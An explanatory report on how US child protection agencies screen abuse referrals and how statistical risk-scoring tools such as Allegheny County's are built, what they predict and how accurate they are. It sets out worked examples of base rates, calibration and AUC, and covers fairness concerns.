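# Which child welfare judgments should remain human: the evidence from screening algorithms and language models

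## From a report of abuse to a decision about a family

In the United States, states or counties run child protective services, the public agencies that receive reports of child abuse and neglect and decide what to do about them. Agencies call each report a referral. Workers screen a referral in when they decide that someone will look into it, and screen it out when they close it without an investigation. Kentucky received 94,868 referrals in 2022 and screened in 37,894 of them, according to *Kentucky’s Children* (2024), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America. Since 2016, some agencies have shown the workers who screen referrals a risk score, which a statistical model computes from past records. More recently, language models, AI systems that produce or analyse text, have begun to draft case notes and summarise files at later stages. Judging whether such software improves decisions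 or makes them worse requires knowing what people were deciding before it arrived, and how well they did it.

### One referral, step by step

In an invented case, a school nurse calls the county hotline about a six-year-old boy. For two weeks he has come to school in the same dirty clothes, he is often hungry, and he has told her that he looks after his two-year-old sister at night while their mother is at work. The nurse is a mandated reporter, meaning the law requires her to report suspected maltreatment. The family lives in the large county in the western United States whose procedure *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes in detail. Mandated reporters make about three quarters of the referrals there. Other places use different names and deadlines, but the order of events is much the same.

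A hotline worker writes down the nurse's account and creates the referral in the county's case management system. A hotline supervisor then sorts it. A report of an infant locked in a car would go at once to the caseworker on duty or to the police, and a call that alleges no abuse or neglect would go to another office or no further. The supervisor and a colleague together settle roughly a quarter of all calls. The rest go to a screening team under criteria listed in state law, which include several earlier reports, an adult in the home with a conviction for violence, or a child under six. This referral qualifies because the sister is two.

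The team is a facilitator, who is a supervisor or administrator, and up to three caseworkers. They have one hour for as many as four referrals, which leaves about fifteen minutes for the boy and his sister. Members sign up for a few sessions a month around their other work, and the membership keeps changing. They read the nurse's account, the agency's records of earlier referrals, and any criminal or family court history. They have not met the boy or heard from his mother. Under state law and guidelines, they must decide whether a child is at imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect. If the hour runs out on a busy day, the lead supervisor decides the remaining referrals alone.

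The team can screen the referral out, send it to an informal family assessment, or order a formal investigation, which must end in a finding. The state requires a formal investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse. Between October 2020 and September 2023, the county screened in 42% of referrals and sent a little under half of those to formal investigation. Suppose the team notices an earlier report about the same household and chooses a formal investigation. It also sets a deadline of either three or five days for a caseworker to see the children.

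The caseworker who visits the family begins with a safety assessment to judge whether a child is in danger now. Immediate danger differs from risk, which is the chance of harm over the coming months or years, and a family can be high on one and low on the other. The caseworker sees the apartment, talks to the boy and his mother, and normally consults a supervisor. If the danger is real but manageable, the caseworker and the mother may agree on a safety plan, such as having an aunt sleep at the apartment on nights when the mother works.

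The caseworker, who by now has help from the school, a doctor and relatives, must decide within 60 days whether the neglect happened. In most states, the caseworker substantiates the allegation if the evidence makes it more likely than not. The mother's name will then usually go on a state registry that can bar her from certain jobs. If the night shifts that led to the referral are in a nursing home, she could lose that job.

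Whether to open a case, which may mean childcare, drug treatment or regular visits, is a separate decision. Haim and Vaithianathan point out that an agency that has established what happened must still ask whether it is likely to happen again, and whether the agency's involvement would make that less likely.

Removal means taking a child from home into foster care or another placement, often with relatives. In an emergency, removal can come before any of this, with a court hearing within days. Otherwise the agency petitions a judge, who hears the caseworker's evidence and the parents' reply. The state can draw federal foster care money only if the judge finds that staying at home would be contrary to the child's welfare and that the agency made reasonable efforts to avoid removal. Federal law requires the court to hold a hearing on the child's permanent home within twelve months. It also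 requires the agency, with some exceptions, to ask the court to end the parents' rights once the child has spent fifteen of the last twenty-two months in foster care. The court can end those rights only on clear and convincing evidence, a standard the US Supreme Court set in 1982.

The judge also decides on reunification, the return of the child. Judges usually consider whether the parents have completed a plan that the agency drew up, but completing it doesn't guarantee the child's return. Kentucky had 8,170 young people in out-of-home care in June 2024, and the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission (2024) examined whether judges were refusing to return children whose families had finished their plans.

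Each stage after screening allows more time, draws on more information and requires a higher standard of proof, but for most families the screening team's decision is the last one.

### Two errors and a base rate

On 27 November 2023, first responders in Louisville, Kentucky, found an eight-year-old girl who weighed 22 pounds. A year earlier, the state had screened out a report that she had had infections and that nobody was bathing her properly (Ladd, 2026, *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl*). The first part of the same investigation, *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they’re at risk* (2026), reports that dozens of Kentucky children die or nearly die every year after the state screens out an earlier report about them. That is a small fraction of the roughly 57,000 referrals the state screened out in 2022, but these are the cases that agencies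 exist to prevent. A death does not prove that the screener misjudged the information available at the time.

The opposite error is to investigate or even break up a family that posed no danger. Haim and Vaithianathan describe needless investigations as burdensome and often stigmatising, and note the fear that they fall most heavily on the poor and on racial minorities. More than two million families a year are investigated in the United States, and most investigations end without a finding of abuse or neglect, according to United Family Advocates (2026), a coalition that campaigns for fewer removals. The coalition also attributes the vast majority of removals to poverty, which is harder to establish because "neglect" is such a broad category. It accounted for 83% of Kentucky's child victims in 2022, by CWLA's count, and it includes both households that have run out of money for food and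 the starvation of the girl in Louisville.

A false negative is a child whom the screener or model did not flag but who later experiences the harm, or whatever event the model predicts. A false positive is a child flagged as high risk who does not experience it. The expected number of each depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all children considered who experience the event.

The base rate in child protection is low. Jefferson County, which contains Louisville, received 19,372 reports in fiscal 2024. The state accepted 4,788 of them (24.7%) and eventually substantiated 15% of those, according to Kentucky Youth Advocates' *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* (2025). That is about 720 reports, or fewer than 4% of the total. The true rate of maltreatment must be higher by an unknown amount, since nobody investigated the other 14,584 reports and an unsubstantiated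 allegation may still be true.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 referrals involve a child in serious danger, and that a screener judges four out of five correctly among both the dangerous and the harmless referrals. The screener catches 32 of the 40 dangerous cases, misses 8, and wrongly sends 192 of the 960 harmless ones to investigation. Caseworkers then visit 224 families and find a child in serious danger in only one visit out of seven. If 400 of the 1,000 referrals had involved such danger, the same screener would have been right about nearly three visits in four. Much of the low yield of investigations therefore comes from the rarity of serious danger, so the yield alone is poor evidence that screeners are careless.

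An agency can always reduce one kind of error by moving its threshold for investigation up or down, but the other kind then increases. To reduce both at once, it needs better information or better judgment, which the makers of risk models offer. A child's death after a screened-out report reaches the newspapers and the legislature, whereas usually only the family knows about a pointless investigation. Haim and Vaithianathan therefore expect agencies to lean towards investigating too much.

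### Screening without a model

For a long time, individual workers screened reports using their own judgment. Agencies then moved to teams, on evidence that groups predict risk somewhat better, and later to checklists. The most common checklist system in the United States is Structured Decision Making, a family of forms for successive points in a case, from the first call to reunification. On the forms that measure risk, the worker answers fixed questions about the family, each answer adds or deducts points, and the total gives the level of risk. For example, an earlier investigation might add one point and a very young child another.

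The form for the first call works more like a series of checks. Kentucky's has two parts, one for screening and one for the priority of the response, according to the state's practice manual, the Kentucky Department for Community Based Services' *C2.3 Acceptance Criteria*. *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, a Kentucky Legislative Research Commission review adopted in October 2026, gives the fullest account of the steps. Pre-screening automatically removes some reports or sends them to a response other than investigation. For the rest, the worker marks which kinds of maltreatment the caller alleges, and the form produces a preliminary recommendation. Staff may then hold a consultation and depart from the recommendation before they record the final decision. They follow a similar sequence to decide how soon someone must respond. So an agency with no predictive model may still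 have software that recommends an answer and a human who can override it.

The review also lists common criticisms of Kentucky's intake: that the screening criteria are narrower than the statute, that the agency does not link repeated reports about a child, and that its neglect screening fails to separate neglect from poverty. The last two would matter to the boy in the invented case, who has an earlier report on file and whose mother cannot pay for a sitter. An agency could link repeated reports through better record-keeping, without predicting anything. But telling a poor household from a dangerous one requires facts that may not be in any database.

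The people who design points-based forms also generally use the same weights in many states and counties without checking them against local outcomes, and the answers depend on how a particular worker sees the family. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that funds much of child welfare, describes the manual tools as slow, open to human error and influence, and of "minimal predictive accuracy". But ACF was arguing for a replacement, and older research that Haim and Vaithianathan cite found that statistically derived checklists predicted better than unaided clinical judgment, so even a poor checklist may be better than none.

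Agencies have worried for years about how consistently people screen reports. Kentucky once set up regional intake teams partly to make screening more uniform, according to an older evaluation for the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services. It rejected a single statewide intake because other states had reported a dramatic rise in investigations after adopting one, which suggests that how an agency organises intake can change how many families it investigates. The legislature's 2026 review does not establish how consistent screening is in Kentucky, because the committee that ordered it asked for an outline of the process and counts of reports and outcomes, not a test of whether two workers would make the same decision about the same report.

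In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, some teams met in the morning and others in the afternoon. After December 2021, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was 11 out of 20 in both sessions. Whether a caseworker visited 11 of every 100 families therefore appears to have depended on when the team met. The difference came from the informal track, to which morning teams sent about 34% of referrals and afternoon teams 20%. Morning teams ordered slightly fewer formal investigations.

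The gap between the morning and afternoon teams should not all be attributed to human whim. Only the morning teams could see the risk score, because of a technical fault in the county's system. The score probably did not create the gap, since in the paper's main estimates access to it slightly lowered the rate of screening in, chiefly for low-risk families. But the county's data do not distinguish morning from afternoon sessions before the score was introduced, so nobody can check whether the gap already existed. The mix of referrals also differed, with somewhat more parental substance abuse in the afternoon. And the score leaves out the current allegation by design, so two sets of referrals with equal scores may contain quite different allegations. The figures are a reason to suspect that unaided screening is uneven, but they don't measure how uneven it is.

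### Where predictive models are in use

A predictive risk model uses past records to estimate the likelihood of a later event, such as removal. The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used since August 2016. Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the study of the western county, co-led the team that built the Allegheny tool. The western county introduced its own model in December 2021. Los Angeles County has piloted a model at a later stage, to help supervisors oversee high-stakes investigations, and Arizona has used predictive modelling to plan policy, according to *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) by Mathematica, the research contractor that worked with both. Only a handful of agencies have adopted such models, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*.

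The federal government wants child welfare agencies to make more use of predictive models. ACF held a roundtable on them in December 2025 and published its brief in March 2026. In the brief, officials described the models as more accurate, more consistent and much less laborious than manual forms. They also proposed using them well beyond the hotline, including for supervising open investigations, monitoring children at home, staffing, and recruiting foster carers. They were more careful about outcomes, writing that trials and other studies show a "potential" to improve safety and reduce disparities.

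In May, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for pilots. The agency tied the programme to its campaign for one foster home for every child in foster care. It argued that models could help by diverting low-risk families and by speeding up the placement of children in danger. Both are predictions about what workers will do with a score, and a county could see one come true without the other. Ten jurisdictions won grants of roughly $600,000 each: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Their three-year projects were due to start on 30 September. States outside the programme can claim back half of certain costs from the federal government.

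Alex Adams, who heads ACF, told StateScoop that all the funded projects concern "decision support, not decision making". Some countries' laws also limit automated decisions. Linda Spears, president of the Child Welfare League of America, was more cautious in Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare*, calling the technology a useful tool that would not fix everything behind poor decisions, in a field short of workers.

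Indiana plans to use an algorithm well after the hotline stage, to match children already in foster care with suitable families, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). It would draw on patterns in past placements that went well, and staff could reject any match. Harmony Gist, the chief of staff at the state's Department of Child Services, described the present method as unstructured and intuitive. She expects the project to use AI in some form, although the department's confidentiality rules restrict that for now. A bad match can lead to another move for the child, but the decision is about where a child should live after a court has acted, and an error does not by itself bring a new family under investigation. The supply of foster homes may be the bigger constraint. Nearly 11,500 Indiana children were living away from home in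 October 2026, the number of foster homes had been falling faster than the number of children, and in 2025 the department kept 228 children in its offices for longer than 23 hours.

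## How a screening score is made and what it predicts

The Allegheny tool is the oldest and best documented of these models. If the school nurse's call about the six-year-old and his sister had come from Pittsburgh, in Allegheny County, a screener there would have read the allegation, looked up the family's records, and then run the tool before making a decision. Screeners get the score with one click in the case management system.

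The score matters only when the screener can choose whether to investigate. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse or severe neglect. Screeners decide about the rest, which are mostly allegations of less severe neglect. These made up 85% of the referrals studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The nurse's report would probably be one of these.

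### The records and the target

Allegheny County has an unusual Data Warehouse that links records about the same person from different public services. It draws on 21 sources, including child protection, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and the county jail, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Screeners could search it before the screening tool existed, but reading the full history of everyone named in a call could take hours, and there was no rule for how much each item should count. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) points out that a father's recent arrest might decide one case and go unnoticed in the next.

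The developers needed past cases with known outcomes to weigh the records consistently. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes how they built Version 2, which the county adopted in December 2018. They began with 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, each pairing one child with one referral, and kept the 45,801 in which the county had screened the child in. For each record, they noted whether the child had entered a court-ordered placement outside the home within two years. The tool therefore estimates the probability that a court will order a child's removal within two years if the agency investigates now.

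Each record had 451 variables, covering the ages of the children and adults, earlier referrals and placements, months in jail or on juvenile probation, and details from the child's birth certificate such as the mother's education. When data are missing, the software enters a zero, although for many kinds of variable it also records that the data are missing. A family that arrived from another state last year may therefore resemble one with no history. In 2017, about one referral in ten got no score because the county had only basic demographic data on the people involved.

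Race is not among the variables, although several of them are correlated with it.

### Fitting the weights

Version 2 uses a form of logistic regression. Each variable x has a weight b, and the weighted sum gives the logarithm of the odds of removal, where p is the probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₅₁x₄₅₁

The weights in this example are invented. If b₀ is −2 and every variable is zero, p is 12%. If an earlier referral in the past year adds 0.6 and a parent's recent jail term adds 0.4, the sum rises to −1 and p to 27%.

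Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights that fit the past cases most closely. With 451 variables that is risky, since some will match the outcomes by coincidence and many are near-duplicates, such as counts of referrals over the last 90, 365 and 548 days. LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) deals with this by putting a price on weights. It looks for the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

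−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₄₅₁|)

Here n is the number of past records, and yᵢ is 1 if a court removed child i and 0 if not. The first part is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. The second part grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how fast it grows. A variable keeps a nonzero weight only if the weight reduces the first part by more than it increases the second. All other weights are exactly zero. The developers chose λ by repeatedly fitting the model on nine tenths of the training records and testing it on the remaining tenth. Of the 451 variables, 126 kept a nonzero weight.

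The models rest on correlations, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge, so a variable's weight is not evidence that it causes the outcome. Many variables may merely stand in for something nobody recorded. A weight of zero doesn't prove that a variable is irrelevant either, because LASSO often keeps one of two nearly identical variables and drops the other.

The developers also tried two methods that combine hundreds of decision trees. These did about as well as LASSO, but LASSO's simple list of weights is easier to install and check for errors. The county offers the weights on request.

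### From a probability to a label on a screen

Screeners see a score from 1 to 20 that ranks a child's estimated risk, not the probability itself. The developers ranked the estimated probabilities and divided them into twenty equal-sized groups, so a score of 20 means the top 5% and a score of 1 the bottom 5%. Even among children who scored 20 in the test data, courts removed only a little over half. The groups cover unequal ranges of risk, so two children who both score 19 may differ more in estimated risk than a child who scores 6 and one who scores 10, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, who admit that the choice of a 20-point scale was "not a principled decision".

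The software scores every child in the household but displays only the highest score. If the boy scored 12 and his sister 16, the screener would see 16, with no sign of which child it belonged to. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of the child records, yet 24% of referrals met the conditions of Version 2's high-risk protocol. The average referral involves more than two children, and one high score is enough to flag the referral, so larger families have more chances of being flagged.

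A protocol is a rule that sets a default decision for certain scores. Version 1 had a protocol only for high scores, and the county changed its protocols when it changed the model.

| | Version 1 (August 2016 to November 2018) | Version 2 (from December 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted event | Removal if screened in; another referral if screened out | Removal if screened in |
| Method | Logistic regression | LASSO |
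| Welfare benefit records | Included | Dropped |
| Birth records | Not included | Added |
| Type of allegation in the current referral | Not included | Added |
| High-risk rule | Removal score of 18 or more, labelled "mandatory screen-in" | Score of 18 or more and a child under 16 |
| Low-risk rule | None | Score of 10 or less and every child at least 12 |

The county stopped predicting whether a child would be referred again, partly because high scores could reflect custody disputes in which relatives repeatedly call about the same quarrel. Black children are also most overrepresented at referral, so a model that predicts future referrals would tend to reproduce that disparity.

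Version 3 has supplied the scores since July 2019. In October 2019 the county widened the low-risk rule to scores of 12 or less where every child is at least seven, and both rules were still in force in April 2024, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The boy and his sister are both under seven, so they could not meet the low-risk rule at any score.

When a referral meets either rule, the screener sees the words "High-Risk Protocol" or "Low-Risk Protocol" instead of the number. Otherwise the screener sees the score on a bar that runs from green to red, with no recommendation. A high-risk referral defaults to an investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval and a written reason to screen it out. A low-risk referral defaults to no investigation, but Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screening it in requires no such approval, although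 the county's 2019 account calls this an override. By their description, going against the high-risk default takes more effort than going against the low-risk one. This favors investigation, as does the agency's fear of missing a dangerous case.

Investigators, later caseworkers and the courts do not see the screening score, and families and their lawyers may not know it either, according to an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. In 2019 the county said it would consider showing the score to managers who oversee investigations, but in 2024 it still withheld the score from everyone beyond screening. Withholding the score keeps it from influencing what an investigator finds in the home, but also leaves parents with no way to challenge a wrong score.

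### A second design, in Douglas County

Vaithianathan's team built a similar model for Douglas County, Colorado, a wealthy suburb of Denver with a poverty rate of 3.7%. The Douglas County Decision Aide went live in February 2019. It too predicts removal within two years, uses LASSO, leaves out race and gives a score from 1 to 20. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the two models differ.

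The county had no equivalent of Allegheny's data warehouse, so the developers used data only from the state's child welfare and public benefits systems. These yielded 460 candidate predictors: 218 on public benefits, 155 on child welfare history, 51 on age and gender, 26 on the people named in the current referral and 10 on active cases. The model contains no jail records, but five predictors concern earlier juvenile justice cases and some of the active cases are court cases.

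The developers set the Douglas County tool's score bands using data from greater Denver, which has more high-risk families, so low scores are more common in Douglas County. The state system matches records overnight, so the score arrives a day after the call, too late to use in an emergency.

The county also gave the score less power. No score triggers a default decision. After a four-week trial of showing the score before or after discussion, the county decided that the screening team should see it only after reaching a decision. Some staff had feared that a team shown a high score first would screen the child in without further thought. The county also debated whether to tell investigators the score, and chose to withhold it. Without the score, an investigator sent out on a mild-sounding call might not understand why she was there and could miss the chance to offer help, but knowing it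 might interfere with her judgment.

A related Colorado tool, studied in the field experiment *Better Together* (2025), lists every child's score and displays the highest most prominently. *Better Together* reports that most of the tool's predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with child protection.

### Removal is not the same as harm

Nobody has a full record of which children suffer abuse, so the developers used removal, which is recorded, as a proxy outcome. It is an imperfect proxy because a child can suffer for years without a court learning of it, and a court may remove a child largely because the family has lost its home. The agency also influences which children are removed, since its investigators gather the evidence and it asks the judge for the order. If the agency was quicker to seek removal in one neighbourhood than in another with the same level of danger,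 the fitted weights will reproduce that difference in later families' scores.

Chouldechova and colleagues write that the developers chose to predict a child's removal from home because it is directly observable, is a good proxy for severe maltreatment, and is outside the screeners' control. If they had predicted whether the agency would substantiate an allegation, staff might have made the prediction come true by substantiating the cases that scored high. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services adds that the removal decision is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge makes it, with lawyers representing the parents, the child and the county.

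That is only partly convincing, because a judge rules only on families the agency brings to court, and the agency brings only families it has investigated. Hiding the score from investigators does help, and so does the timing of Version 2's data. They end in July 2016, a month before the tool went live, so the tool's scores cannot have influenced those removals. A model refitted on later cases would lack that protection.

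The stronger reply uses data from outside the child welfare system. The developers linked the referrals to records from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh and found that children with high scores received more treatment for injuries, including injuries classed as abusive. As a check, they also looked at cancer, which child protection records should not predict, and found no strong link. So the score reflects something about children's safety as well as the agency's habits, though the hospital data cannot separate the two.

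Chouldechova and colleagues propose an "oracle test", which asks what concerns would remain if a model could predict perfectly which children will enter foster care. Agencies would still not know whether those children were the ones in most danger, or whether any help could have kept them at home. How agencies describe the score therefore matters. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years, which is not the event the model predicts.

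### The families nobody investigated

Version 2's developers set aside 36,410 of their 82,211 records because the county had screened those children out. They had to, because nobody can observe what an investigation would have led to if none took place. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision-maker selected, possibly for reasons the database doesn't record.

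Suppose 200 past referrals concern toddlers who live with a grandparent. Screeners usually find the grandparent reassuring and investigate only the 40 cases in which the caller sounded frightened. Courts remove 12 of those 40 children, or 30%. If the agency had investigated all 200, courts might have removed 20, or 10%. The model has no variable for the caller's tone, so if it is fitted to those 40 cases, it would treat living with a grandparent as a sign of high risk. It would then score the next 200 such toddlers too high.

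Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they extend results from investigated cases to all referrals. Two facts make it less serious in Allegheny. Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated almost half of the referrals that the model rates lowest-risk and screened out about a quarter of those it rates highest-risk, so the training data include families at all levels of predicted risk. The hospital comparison also covered all 82,211 records, including those of children whom the county never investigated. Neither fact shows that the probabilities are right for those children. Any test of accuracy that uses only investigated families has the same limitation.

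### Whose lives are in the database

A family that relies on a public clinic for therapy or drug treatment leaves a record in the county's data warehouse, while a family with private insurance can get the same care without leaving one. Chouldechova and colleagues themselves raise the concern that agencies hold more data on poor families simply because they are poor, so a model may flag them more often. They warn that the original bias will grow if past investigations then raise the next score. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) extends the concern to communities of colour.

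The county replies that using a service does not by itself raise the score. In Version 1, 45% of families who received benefits such as food assistance had lower scores than similar families who did not, and the effect depended on who received the service, what type it was and how recently they received it. Version 2 dropped all benefits records because the data no longer matched those used to build the model, not to make the score fairer. It kept other signs of poverty. Its 126 variables include the local poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. In Douglas County, where benefits data make up nearly half of the candidate predictors, the developers reply that staff already had a right to see all the data and that an investigation is meant to protect a family, not punish it, though a parent under investigation may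 disagree.

The developers also argue that the screeners the model advises may judge a family by its neighbourhood when they are in a hurry, and that nobody can inspect how much weight they give it. This is a fair criticism of human screening, but the records are still incomplete.

In *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argue that design choices like these can amount to policy decisions. Their objections include risk by association, the collection of too much data, and the lack of any way to amend past data, according to a summary by the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups. Version 2's list of variables supports the objection about risk by association. One variable records whether a parent was ever on juvenile probation, so something the boy's mother did at fifteen could affect her son's score, and nothing she does now can change the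 entry. By contrast, the county said in 2019 that the tool loses access to unfounded reports once the state's rules require their deletion, which can be little more than a year later. But Rittenhouse and colleagues note that a 2018 change in the law let counties keep records in their own databases after the state had deleted them.

### What the nurse said

Version 2 records the category of the allegation but none of the caller's words. In the nurse's example, the boy might tell her only that he gives his sister cereal when she wakes at night, or he might add that he lights the gas stove to keep her warm. If the screener files the call under neglect in both cases, all 126 variables have the same values and the score is the same.

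Version 1 of Allegheny's tool did not use even the category of the allegation, and neither does the Douglas County tool. The developers meant the model to estimate long-term risk from the family's history while the screener judged the events of the day. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes Allegheny's tool as an aid for calls in which the information is thin or inconclusive. Allegheny's screeners nonetheless asked for the allegation to count, and the county gave way because including it increased the screeners' confidence in the score. The developers added only the category. In Colorado they could not have used the text of the allegation anyway, because the state's servers do not hold it.

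Chouldechova and colleagues warned that Version 1 could easily miss an acute incident that called for an immediate visit, so they ruled out full automation until a system could assess every relevant risk. In the screening office, only the person who reads the nurse's report can know that the lit stove puts the two children in danger tonight.

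## How accurate the scores are

A score that leaves out a detail such as a lit stove may still predict well whether a child will be removed from home. An agency can check by comparing past scores with what happened later. Researchers measure accuracy in several ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a claim that a score is accurate is of little use unless it names the measure.

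### What a score of 20 means

In Douglas County, workers see the score and a chart of the predicted removal rate at each score. A child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance of removal within 24 months, and a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026).

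If 50 of 1,000 referred children score 20, courts will remove about 35% of them, or 18 children, within two years and leave the other 32 at home. That 35% is the positive predictive value of a score of 20, meaning the share of flagged children who experience the predicted event.

These figures justify a closer look at the 50 families before anyone closes their referrals, because about 18 of their files would involve a future removal, compared with at most two or three of 50 files with scores below 9. The figures don't justify treating the parents as dangerous, let alone removing a child, because most children who score 20 stay at home. The score can't distinguish the 18 from the other 32. Some of the 32 may have stayed at home because the investigation brought help, or because nobody discovered the harm, so a child counted as a false positive may still have been in danger. Some of the 18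 removals may also have been unnecessary.

The arithmetic holds only if the model is calibrated, meaning that courts remove about 35% of the children given a 35% chance of removal, about 5% of those given a 5% chance, and so on. Calibration can fail when a model is used in a new place or gets older, so an agency should check the percentages against local outcomes before displaying them.

Vaithianathan and colleagues set up automatic checks in Douglas County. The software raises an alert when a variable's 100-day average stays more than three standard deviations from the original data for 30 days in a row. They concede that the checks could miss a serious error, such as a database that swapped the codes for men and women.

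### How well the models rank children

An agency that only wants to know which referrals to read first can do without exact probabilities, as long as the order is right. The usual measure of order is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, a researcher lowers the threshold for flagging a child step by step from the highest score to the lowest. At each step she plots the true positive rate (the share of removed children above the threshold) against the false positive rate (the share of other children above it). The area under the curve equals a probability:

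AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

Here S₁ is the score of a randomly chosen child whom a court removed, and S₀ is the score of a randomly chosen child who stayed at home. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

Chouldechova and colleagues published AUCs for Allegheny in 2018, after finding two mistakes in their own earlier tests. They had put some siblings from a referral into the training data and others into the test data. Courts often remove siblings together, so the training data partly revealed the outcomes in the test data. The developers had also used all the records, including the test data, to choose the variables. Both mistakes made the model look more accurate than it was. With the mistakes corrected, a close copy of Version 1 had an AUC of 0.74. Logistic regression on all of the roughly 800 variables did worse, at 0.70, probably because the extra variables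 led it to fit more coincidences. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.80.

The difference between 0.74 and 0.80 is easier to judge in numbers of children. Courts removed about 13% of the children Allegheny County investigated, or 130 in 1,000. If the county flagged the top quarter of scores, the copy of Version 1 would flag 70 of the 130 removed children and miss 60. It would also flag 174 of the 870 children who stayed at home, so 29% of the flagged children would be ones the courts removed (the positive predictive value). XGBoost would flag nine more of the removed children and nine fewer of the others.

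Those figures describe Version 1, which Allegheny replaced at the end of 2018. In January 2026, Haim and Vaithianathan reported an AUC of 0.762 for the western county's model. That AUC means that, about three times in four, a removed child scores higher than a child who stayed at home. Haim and Vaithianathan call this good discrimination, but they say accuracy may have declined since the pandemic changed how the community reports families. The model's 221,519 training records and 460 variables match the counts for Douglas County, so the two counties probably share a model.

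### Screeners and checklists on the same outcome

A score with an AUC of 0.76 still makes many errors, so its value depends on how it compares with human judgment. Chouldechova and colleagues trace the research favouring statistics over expert judgment back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. Haim and Vaithianathan compared the score with staff decisions directly. They found that staff screening decisions in the western county failed to predict which children courts would remove over the next two years, and that a rule based on the score alone would have done better.

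In Douglas County, the developers calculated scores for referrals that staff had already screened between January 2016 and April 2017. Staff had screened in 46% of the children who scored 1, and only 0.3% of those later entered a placement. They had screened out more than 40% of the children who scored 20, and within two years 27% of those had been referred again and entered a placement. This second result also bears on the selective labels problem, because the agency had at first declined to investigate these children.

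Both comparisons favour the model in one way, because its developers trained it to predict removal within two years, whereas screeners must by law assess imminent danger. A screener who sends a caseworker to see a bruised child from a family with no history may be right even if the child never enters care. But removal usually follows an investigation, which should have made the screeners' decisions look more predictive than they were. They still predicted removal poorly, and that result is hard to dismiss even though Vaithianathan led the team that built the Douglas tool and co-wrote both analyses.

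Neither analysis compares the model with a checklist, such as Structured Decision Making, completed for the same children and tested on the same removals. A county about to replace its forms would need that comparison to know how much it would gain.

### Injuries and deaths

The agency influences removals, so a harder test is whether the scores predict harm recorded by someone outside the agency. The Allegheny developers ran one such test by comparing scores with hospital data. Haim and Vaithianathan cite the Colorado experiment reported in *Better Together* as further evidence that a tool of this kind also predicts hospital-treated injuries.

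Vaithianathan and colleagues searched the greater Denver data for children who had a severe, near-fatal or fatal incident of maltreatment more than 60 days after a scored referral. The gap was meant to exclude the incident that had prompted the referral. They found 432 such children. About 27% of the cases followed a score of 19 or 20, the top tenth of the scale, and 5.8% followed a score in the bottom quarter. Children who had ever scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to have a recorded death or near-death (95% confidence interval 2.64 to 5.76).

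This evidence is weaker than the hospital data because the incidents come from the state's own child welfare records and because the developers used each child's highest score. A child with five referrals had five chances to reach 19, so some of the apparent success may come from the number of referrals alone. Even using the highest scores, about seven in ten deaths and near-deaths had no earlier score of 19 or 20.

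Deaths are so rare that a fourfold increase in risk still leaves each child's risk tiny. In Illinois, 2.16 of every 100,000 children died of maltreatment in 2016, according to Chapin Hall, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The rate among referred children must be higher, so suppose it is 20 in 100,000. The table below takes the Version 1 copy's true positive rate (54%) and false positive rate (20%) at the top-quarter threshold and applies them to events of different rarity. The middle row uses the removal rate from the western county, where courts removed about 2% of referred children within 720 days.

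| Event | Children affected per 100,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal after an investigation, Allegheny | 13,000 | 7,020 | 17,400 | 29% |
| Removal after a referral, western county | 2,000 | 1,080 | 19,600 | 5% |
| Death from maltreatment, assumed rate | 20 | 11 | 19,996 | 0.05% |

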